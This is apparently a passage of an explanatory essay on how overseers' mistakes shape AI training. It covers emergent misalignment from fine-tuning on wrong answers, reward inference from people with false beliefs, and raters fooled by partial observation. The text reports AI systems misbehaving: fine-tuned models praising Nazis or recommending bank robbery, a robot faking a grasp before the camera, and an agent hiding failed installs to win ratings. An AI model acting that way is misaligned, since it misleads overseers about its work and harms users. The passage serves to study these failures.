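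similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every answer.

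The team repeated weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Students gained less on tasks where they resembled their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this reflects the accuracy gap between the two models, and controlling for that gap shrank the correlation to −0.35. That is still statistically significant, but Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation.

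When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student answered 71.9% of test questions correctly, so it resisted most of the errors that it had the knowledge to resist. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was correct only 42.2% of the time, so a student that relies on its own judgment also loses some of its supervisor's valid corrections.

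Shared errors may become more common as developers use AI models as raters. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across different developers. When they had nine models judge other models' answers, every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Voting removes independent errors, but a panel of such judges may share too many errors for a vote to help.

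### Wrong answers that change conduct elsewhere

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The resulting model wrote bad code, and it also sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about unrelated subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

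The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives Betley and colleagues' rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues used a second language model to grade each answer, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent.

Edward Turner and colleagues got a stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on each of these datasets with 168 questions from other fields. The models gave misaligned answers 27% of the time after training on medical or sports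 advice and 35% after training on financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on the same risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding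 a model for wrong answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the characters a model has learned to write. They broke the model's internal activity into many features and looked for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. One was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, training makes bad advice more likely most easily by strengthening a character who would give it, and that character also behaves badly elsewhere. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, likewise argue that training produces general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the subject of the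 data.

Nadaf's experiment supports the idea. In a model that had not yet learned any bad advice, he identified internal directions that separate reckless speakers from careful ones. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. It also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, which may be hard to separate from the misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They found that models gave more malicious answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. If they are right, a demonstrator's errors would do the most harm on neighboring subjects and less on more distant ones.

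The size of the effect is also in dispute. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and reports that stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that reported rates vary with the judge and its thresholds, and that a model damaged by fine-tuning can look misaligned. The published percentages are therefore not a reliable way to tell which data are worst, but several laboratories have found the same contrast between training on wrong answers and training on correct answers in the same fields.

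### How many wrong answers it takes

All the answers in these datasets were bad. Real overseers are usually right, so the effect of mixing right and wrong answers matters more. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 examples each time and varied the share of wrong ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice, but not until 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed the usual test.

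Other studies found very different thresholds. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's safety and technical performance both dropped markedly with only 10% wrong data. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time after training on no harmful examples, 95.1% when three quarters of the examples were harmful, and 84.5% when all were harmful.

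Some of the disagreement may come from which prompts researchers test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the usual questions, then asked them again with an instruction to answer in a template resembling the code examples.

| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | With template, 20% insecure code | With template, 90% insecure code |
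|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The models had learned to behave differently in contexts that looked like code, and the good examples had not cancelled the bad ones. The same thing happened with recipes. The researchers put poison in all the fish recipes, which made up 20% of the data, and left the others harmless. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

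Errors that cluster in one topic could therefore have an effect that a general test misses, even if they are a small part of the data. An honest overseer's errors often cluster, because people tend to be wrong about the things they don't understand.

Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce their insecure-code model's misaligned answers to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery but attributes most of it to a difference in answer length. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 good conversations and still found misaligned answers to 0.4% of questions in the code template, about ten times the rate without the template.

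### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues ran a control that has shaped the debate about why the effect occurs. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable examples for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The researchers suggested that the stated purpose gave the assistant a non-malicious reason to write the bad code.

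Later experiments weaken this result without overturning it. Dubiński and colleagues put the usual questions inside a request for class materials, and GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o, the rate for the educational version was only 0.3%. Nadaf did not reproduce the original contrast in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5–8.0%. He detected an effect of the stated purpose only in the first training step, which pushed the model about 7% more strongly toward misaligned answers when the code had no innocent explanation.

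Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the control into a training technique. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it before testing. The models still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment on other subjects. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad code less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. They think the class requests work the same way.

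An explanation apparently does not need to mention malice. Another of their instructions said that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error but that the assistant is otherwise helpful, honest and harmless. This also worked, whereas a similar instruction that did not mention errors failed.

Apparent malice can't be the whole cause either, because harmless data can also cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that a model became somewhat misaligned when trained to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not when trained to express popular ones.

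### Honest mistakes and answers the model disbelieves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from data that researchers deliberately made wrong. In most cases a language model wrote the bad answers on instruction, and no demonstrator sincerely believed them. The closest test with real human data is a preliminary one, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written datasets. After five to ten steps the models became mildly misaligned but also slightly incoherent. The researchers had not selected these datasets for mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of mistakes in particular.

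A sincere mistake may still look careless or ill-meant in writing, and the model learns only from the written text. But honest mistakes are usually plausible, which might set them apart. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether plausibility matters, using harmless questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. They asked a model for wrong answers, then had it make each answer worse three times. Another model graded the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels.

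In one arithmetic problem, the correct answer was 108. A mildly wrong solution had correct reasoning but gave 110, a slip a person might make. A very wrong solution used several misread numbers and gave 240. In trivia, wrong answers ranged from placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid to saying it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

The open model Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest arithmetic errors, and to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had assigned the wrong answers a lower probability. The models trained on the worst errors gave false answers to open-ended questions, but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

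This seems to conflict with the OpenAI results, where subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. But the OpenAI grader excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those answers. GPT-4o had also written the subtle errors on request, so it could presumably identify them as wrong. And even subtly bad medical advice can hurt a patient, while a wrong answer about a cake can't do much harm. The two studies may therefore have used similar names for different variables.

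In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues kept the false claims the same and changed how they produced the training answers. They took 12 recent events and invented a false outcome for each. For one dataset, they told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave a model a description of a world in which the outcome had happened, including its consequences. They removed the instructions and descriptions before training, so the student saw only questions and answers.

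The coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers also used a simple classifier on the student's internal activity to estimate how strongly it still represented the true outcome as true. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned the student became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions. Twelve facts are a small sample, and the two datasets differed in wording, which could account for some of the difference in misalignment. Filters for harmful content flagged at most about 2% of the false answers, compared with 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

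If training on wrong answers changes a model's conduct on other subjects because the model disbelieves those answers, a demonstrator's sincerity offers limited protection. Suppose a physician writes sample answers using a dose that was standard when she trained but has since proved dangerous. She believes the dose is correct. Her answers would be about as improbable as a deliberate falsehood to a model trained on the newer guidelines, but not to a model trained only on the old ones. The more capable model is better placed to ignore her error, but if training continues until it repeats the dose anyway, its conduct on other subjects may also change more.

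## People who misunderstand how the world works

A junior doctor prescribes too much of a drug because he doesn't know that kidney patients need a lower dose. He wants his patient to recover, and his choice is sensible given what he believes the drug will do. An AI system that copies this knowledge-based mistake will also prescribe too much, and one that infers his goal from the prescription may conclude that he wants the patient to have an excessive dose.

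The dynamics of an environment are the rules that determine what each action leads to. The usual methods for inferring rewards assume that the person knows the true dynamics. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe everyday cases where this assumption fails. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an algorithm that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The same behavior could come from a mistake (he believes the drug works), a slip (he picked up the wrong pill) or no error at all (he wants its side effects).

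### A detour around a safe cliff

Suppose a person has to walk to a goal. The direct path takes 5 steps, 3 of them on tiles at the edge of a cliff, and a path farther inland takes 9. The ground is firm and nobody can slip, but she thinks it is slippery, so she takes the 9 steps. The algorithm knows that the ground is firm and assumes that she knows it too. If each step costs 1 point, it can explain her detour only by a dislike of the edge tiles themselves. Writing c for the penalty per edge tile, the long path is better only if

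5 + 3c > 9, or c > 4/3

More demonstrations raise the probability that the algorithm assigns to this false preference. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person with no dislike of edges would take the long path 1.8% of the time, and a person with a penalty of 2 would take it 88% of the time. Each long walk multiplies the odds in favor of the penalty by 49. After two walks the factor is about 2,400, and after five about 280 million. All five walks result from one false belief, but the model treats each as separate evidence, as it did with the commuter's habit.

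The inferred penalty depends on what she fears. Suppose she thinks that a fall would be as bad as 100 extra steps and that she has a 2% chance of slipping on each edge tile. Crossing three tiles would then carry a 5.9% chance of falling, which is as bad as 5.9 extra steps, so with enough data the algorithm will infer a penalty of about 2 steps per tile. It treats her estimate of the danger as a dislike of the tiles themselves. A robot trained on this reward would take up to five extra steps to avoid three edge tiles, even beside a cliff with a railing.

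Underestimating a danger can do more harm. Suppose the true chance of slipping is 10% per edge tile, but the overseer believes it is zero and takes the short path. That path has a 27% chance of a fall, so an algorithm that assumes she knows the risk will infer that a fall is no worse than about 15 extra steps. A robot trained on the inferred reward will risk falling to save a little time.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar growth of false confidence. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she puts it off until the last day. After six days, an algorithm that assumed near-rational planning was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the algorithm's estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because it now attributed all her behavior to random noise. An algorithm that allowed for procrastination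 never became confident that she didn't care. Alice's error is in her planning rather than her beliefs, but the first algorithm goes wrong in the same way.

They also warn that predicting a person's behavior accurately does little to ensure that an algorithm has identified her goals. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100, an algorithm that models her as enjoying boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. An algorithm that has identified the goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it may predict fewer days correctly.

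### Changing the belief but not the goal

These examples assume that people's feedback follows their beliefs about the dynamics. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 211 participants, most of them students at Arizona State University. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who had to cross a grid with cliffs to fetch a cookie. The researchers told one group that the ground was stable and the cliff edges completely safe, and told the other that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped toward the cliffs. Both groups had the same goal, and nobody saw Elfie walk, so participants couldn't find out whether these descriptions were true.

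Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a route to correct it, and placed obstacles that made Elfie stop and replan. The researchers scored each response by whether the resulting route was closer to the best route for slippery ground or for stable ground.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the participant's belief. They measured how far the instruction moved the slip rating, then how far feedback varied with the rating among people who had received the same instruction. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the instruction's influence that passed through belief. The direct effect is the remainder. The researchers analyzed participants who saw grassy maps separately from those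 who saw icy ones. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

| Effect of saying that the ground is stable | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback for each unit of slip rating | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, through the rating | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

A negative effect means that feedback shifted toward the stable-ground route. Both indirect effects were statistically significant, but the difference between grass and ice was not significant. Shaheen and colleagues also found no significant difference between preferences, corrections and interventions, so developers probably can't avoid the problem by switching to another kind of feedback.

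The instruction clearly changed the feedback, by about one standard deviation in total on both kinds of map. It is less certain how much of this change passed through belief. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but could not assign the beliefs, and cautious people may both expect more slips and prefer longer routes. The analysis reduces this problem by controlling for each person's ratings and routes from before the instruction. The direct effect could come from beliefs that a single five-point question missed, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted.

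Outside the laboratory, false beliefs are usually subtler than these, and people can often watch the system act. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious overseer may never let the system take the action that would prove her wrong.

### What raters believe the agent can do

A rater can understand the environment perfectly and still misjudge the agent, the system in training. For example, a rater who overestimates how well a car steers may prefer a fast route along a cliff that is dangerous for that car. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) judge an action partly by what they expect the agent to do next. Its model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but scores each action by how well it would turn out if the agent then behaved as the rater imagines.

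In one example, a safe action earns 0 points. A risky action leads to a second choice, where one move earns 10 points and the other loses 10. If the agent picks the losing move with probability q, the risky action is worth 10 − 20q points on average. A rater who assumes the agent will never pick the losing move values the risky action at 10 and prefers it. If the trained agent picks the losing move 70% of the time, the risky action is worth −4, so training on her preference teaches the agent to choose an action that is worse than the safe one.

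Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If the rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained agent loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 points can cost up to 20. The proof covers a simplified case in which raters compare single steps without noise and the agent obeys every preference.

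They then simulated agents on a small grid with cliffs. The agents made a fixed share of their moves at random, and the simulated raters had their own, sometimes wrong, beliefs about that share. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Raters' belief about random moves | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
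| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when raters' beliefs about them were correct. The fourth, which made 10% of its moves at random, did best with raters who thought it made no random moves. Raters who distrusted a flawless agent lowered the result by up to 6.2 points, and raters who were overconfident in the most error-prone agent lowered it by up to 3.6.

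To see whether real raters behave this way, the researchers had people compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no video. Participants who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also included only 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many failed the attention checks, and it counted only the answers that those 138 were extremely confident about.

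Preferring the slow clip is reasonable if the car drives badly. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge actions by the best behavior that training on their comparisons can achieve, which may fall well short of perfection. Raters can hardly work out for themselves what that behavior is, so the researchers suggest that developers tell them about the agent's known limitations or, if training is already under way, show them its latest behavior.

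### How much a slightly wrong model can cost

Developers will never have a perfect model of what people believe, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They represent the reward as a set of numbers, θ, and measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

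Their first theorem is pessimistic. It applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and to any assumed model and set of recordings. However small a divergence ε one chooses, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by less than ε in every situation and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but for whom

‖θ(inferred) − θ(true)‖² > ½ × (largest possible squared distance between two values of θ)

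The proof constructs a demonstrator who follows the model, except that she strongly favors actions in a tiny interval around each recorded one. The intervals can be so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence. But every recorded action falls inside one, so the algorithm treats her quirks as evidence about the reward. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her quirks would have to match the data exactly.

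Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Plotted against θ, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downward everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Raising the reward for chocolate then can't turn someone who prefers chocolate toward vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected ‖θ(inferred) − θ(true)‖² ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The divergence here is averaged over the situations the demonstrator reaches. With plenty of data, the true reward can't fit her actions much worse than the best-fitting reward does, since the gap in average log-probability is at most the divergence. Because of the curvature, that gap grows with the squared distance between the two rewards, so they must be close when the divergence is small. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence reduces the bound on the error itself by only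 about 30%.

For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues also show that

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × Δ

where Δ is the largest gap between the believed and the true probabilities of what an action leads to. The guarantee is weak in practice. One of their test environments had five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, which makes the multiplier 75,000. Small false beliefs really can change behavior a great deal. In the cliff example, believing in a 2% chance of slipping raises the probability of the long path from 2% to 87%.

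The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In three grid worlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves went astray, which was 30% of the time, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad, when the simulated pilots misjudged the thrusters' power.

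Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching pads that were off to one side. The closer the assumed model was to the imitated players, the more accurately the algorithm inferred where the pad was. In all these tests the algorithm had to infer only one number, and in the test with human data the researchers improved the model by mixing in more of the right answer, which real developers can't do. Log-concavity also fails in some simple tasks, including the paper's example of a nine-square grid where moving up is best if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

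Other theoretical work uses a stricter standard of success, under which the inferred reward must have exactly the right best policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that nearly all behavior models fail this standard when the assumed dynamics are wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this happens even when the error in the dynamics is arbitrarily small, because rewards that are equivalent under one set of dynamics may not be equivalent under another.

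For example, suppose pressing a button turns on a green or red light with equal probability. A reward of 1 point for either color averages 1 point per press. So does a reward of 1,000,000 points for green and −999,998 for red, and the two lead to the same behavior. But if green comes up 51% of the time, the second reward averages about 20,000 points. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves a similar result for errors in the discount factor.

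Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data determine a single reward. The 2022 paper also includes the caveat that small errors in the dynamics will presumably lead to similar, if not identical, behavior. The results are therefore compatible, and a slightly wrong model is less of a risk for a developer who can narrow the possible rewards to a few plausible ones.

### When a wrong model is worse than no data

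The usual Boltzmann model can be badly wrong. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with one flaw each. Some overestimated their control over chance events, some were too optimistic about outcomes, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers then inferred each person's reward twice, once with a model of the actual flaw and once with the Boltzmann model.

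Using the wrong model of the person harmed reward inference much more than the person's flaw did. The inferred reward could even be less accurate than the algorithm's starting guess, in which case the algorithm would have done better to ignore the person.

When the learner had the right model of people's flaws, some flaws made their behavior reveal more about what they wanted than rational behavior would. Suppose two rewards lie on either side of a dangerous hole. A rational walker keeps clear of the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her route doesn't show her preference. An overoptimistic walker heads straight for the reward she prefers. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about their reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed about one of the two bits needed to identify it.

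An algorithm given the right type of flaw often beat the Boltzmann model, even with the wrong estimate of the flaw's strength. An algorithm that allows for exaggerated fear of cliffs may therefore do well even if its estimate of the exaggeration is off. But each simulated person had only one flaw, and real people have several.

### Why behavior alone can't separate preferences from errors

An algorithm might try to learn a person's flaws from her behavior along with her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy,

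π = p(R)

and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one. The cliff walker's detour fits at least four.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive quickly and safely | Plans well but wrongly believes that the edge is slippery |
| To arrive quickly and stay off edge tiles | Plans well with correct beliefs |
| To arrive late and fall | Has the same false belief and always does the opposite of what would serve her goal |
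| Nothing | Follows this route regardless of any goal |

Any reward is compatible with any behavior, because one can always define a planner that produces that behavior whatever the reward. If an assistant has no other information, then whatever it does, it will lose at least half as much as it possibly could under some compatible reward.

Observers can't resolve this ambiguity by watching a person in more environments, as they can with some others in inverse reinforcement learning, because the proof already assumes that they know what she would do in every situation. If she walks along the edge once it has a railing, she may have avoided it before because she was afraid of slipping, or because she dislikes edges without railings.

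When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails here too. Given the policy, a very short program produces the explanation in which she wants nothing. A realistic explanation needs more information, such as how strongly each bias acts on each kind of decision. They argue that realistic explanations need longer programs but don't prove it, and program length depends on the programming language. But simplicity also can't rule out the perverse walker in the third row, because her description differs from the sensible one by little more than two minus signs.

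People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will let machines make these judgments too.

### Learning beliefs and rewards together

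One way to add assumptions is to assign a probability to each combination of belief and reward before observing anything. Bayes' rule then gives

P(belief, reward | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | belief, reward) × P(belief, reward)

*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) uses this formula to infer a person's goal together with her beliefs about a robot.

Suppose an algorithm applies the formula to the cliff walker, starting with a 20% chance that she fears slipping, a 10% chance that she dislikes edge tiles, and a 70% chance of neither. Fear and dislike each give the long path a probability of 87%. After one long walk, the three chances are 64%, 32% and 5%. After five, fear has 67% and dislike 33%. The data have ruled out the third possibility, but fear is still exactly twice as likely as dislike. This uncertainty is appropriate, and better than certainty about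 a false preference, but more walks won't show which explanation is right.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) avoid this problem by first observing people on tasks whose goals are already known. If the developer has asked the walker to reach the goal as fast as she safely can, and she still takes 9 steps, the detour reveals her belief. The algorithm searches for the dynamics under which her actions would have been close to optimal, then uses those believed dynamics to infer her goals on new tasks.

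The two-stage method needs several known tasks, because a single task allows an absurd solution in which the demonstrator believes that every action leads straight to the goal. It also helps to assume that the demonstrator expects only outcomes that some action could really produce. In a simulated grid world, the two-stage method recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrators, while the standard method failed. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than guessing but much worse than the two-stage method.

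Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they expected a slower game. For each command, it then worked out where the craft would have gone in that slower game and chose the real command that came closest to that result. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

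The experiment shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that players held them. Someone who understands the physics but reacts too slowly might produce similar data. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The method also assumes that people accept the goal they are given and carry the same beliefs into the next task.

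Attempts to learn flaws without specifying their type have had less success. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planning, including its biases. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit over the Boltzmann model as very limited, and Hong and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) had better results with a narrower aim. It inferred people's skill along with their preferences, and recovered preferences that unskilled users had failed to demonstrate. But it assumed that the person and the robot shared the same understanding of the task's dynamics, so it doesn't cover false beliefs.

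### Asking people, and telling them

Developers can also ask people what they believe. Shaheen and colleagues' slip rating is a simple example. If someone rated firm ground near 5, a developer would know that a detour probably reflects fear.

*RENEW* (2026) collects such judgments as comparisons. People see two imagined sequences of events and choose the more plausible one, regardless of which outcome they prefer. If an error in a learned simulation lets a robot pass through a wall, a rater asked which outcome she prefers may choose that sequence because the robot arrives sooner, but a rater asked which is plausible will reject it because walls are solid. The method then fits the simulation's dynamics with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the probability that the simulation gives each sequence in place of a reward.

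*RENEW* relies on people being right about the physical world and uses their answers to correct the machine. Where developers already know the true dynamics, they could use the same questions to find a person's false beliefs. But people can't always report the beliefs they act on. For example, a player who keeps crashing a lander may be unable to say what she expected the thrusters to do.

If developers know the truth and can guess what people get wrong, the easiest remedy is to tell people the truth before they give feedback. In the Elfie experiment, a few lines of text moved people's beliefs by about one standard deviation or more, even when the pictures suggested the opposite. But developers can't correct a false belief they hold themselves, and if they also built it into the dynamics the algorithm assumes, the behavior of demonstrators who share it will look perfectly rational.

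## Raters who cannot see what the system did

A rater who understands how the world works can still misjudge an action because they cannot see the decisive fact. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's comparisons of short video clips. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

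The raters made a perceptual error. They knew what a grasp was and wanted to see one, but a flat picture from a single angle doesn't show how far the hand is from the object. The robot learned with Christiano and colleagues' algorithm, which assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption didn't help here, because the raters were paying attention.

### Why more raters do not help

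Raters all see the same illusion, so a majority vote can't remove the error. Anyone who compares a fake grasp with a visible miss, in which the hand closes beside the ball, will prefer the fake, even on a second viewing. The camera causes the error, so adding a second camera would help more than adding any number of raters.

Training can also make the illusion more common. Suppose that at first nine in ten clips that look like a grasp show a real one, so raters can reasonably trust what they see. The robot succeeds in 30% of its attempts to grasp the ball, but it can place its hand in front of the ball 90% of the time. Both earn the same reward when they look right, so faking a grasp earns three times as much on average. As the robot fakes more often, a clip that looks like a grasp becomes weaker evidence of a real one, and raters cannot tell this from the clips.

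### Rewarding what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what standard methods learn from raters in this position. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happened, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. She then chooses between outputs by the Boltzmann formula, using the reward she expects on average under that belief. A learning algorithm that assumes she saw everything will infer the apparent reward:

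G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here s is everything that happened, and O(s) is the part the rater sees. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she assigns, given what she sees, to each possible course of events s′, and G(s′) is the true reward for s′. The rater overestimates the system when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower.

Lang and colleagues define two failures, neither of which requires the system to intend anything, by comparing the system with the policy that earns the most true reward. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better to raters than that policy does, and they overestimate it more. In overjustification, raters underestimate the system less than they do that policy, but it earns less true reward because it spends effort on proving its worth. The paper's example is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser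 on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation is worth −5 points, or −6 if the agent used a command that suppresses the error message.

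Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (1 point in total) or that it hid a failure (−5), so she values that log at −2. If the log shows an error, she knows the total is −4, so she rates a hidden failure above a reported one. Installing CUDA with errors logged is worth 3.5 points on average, and she values it correctly. Installing it with errors hidden is worth 3.0, but she values it at 4.5, so training selects it, a result called deceptive inflation.

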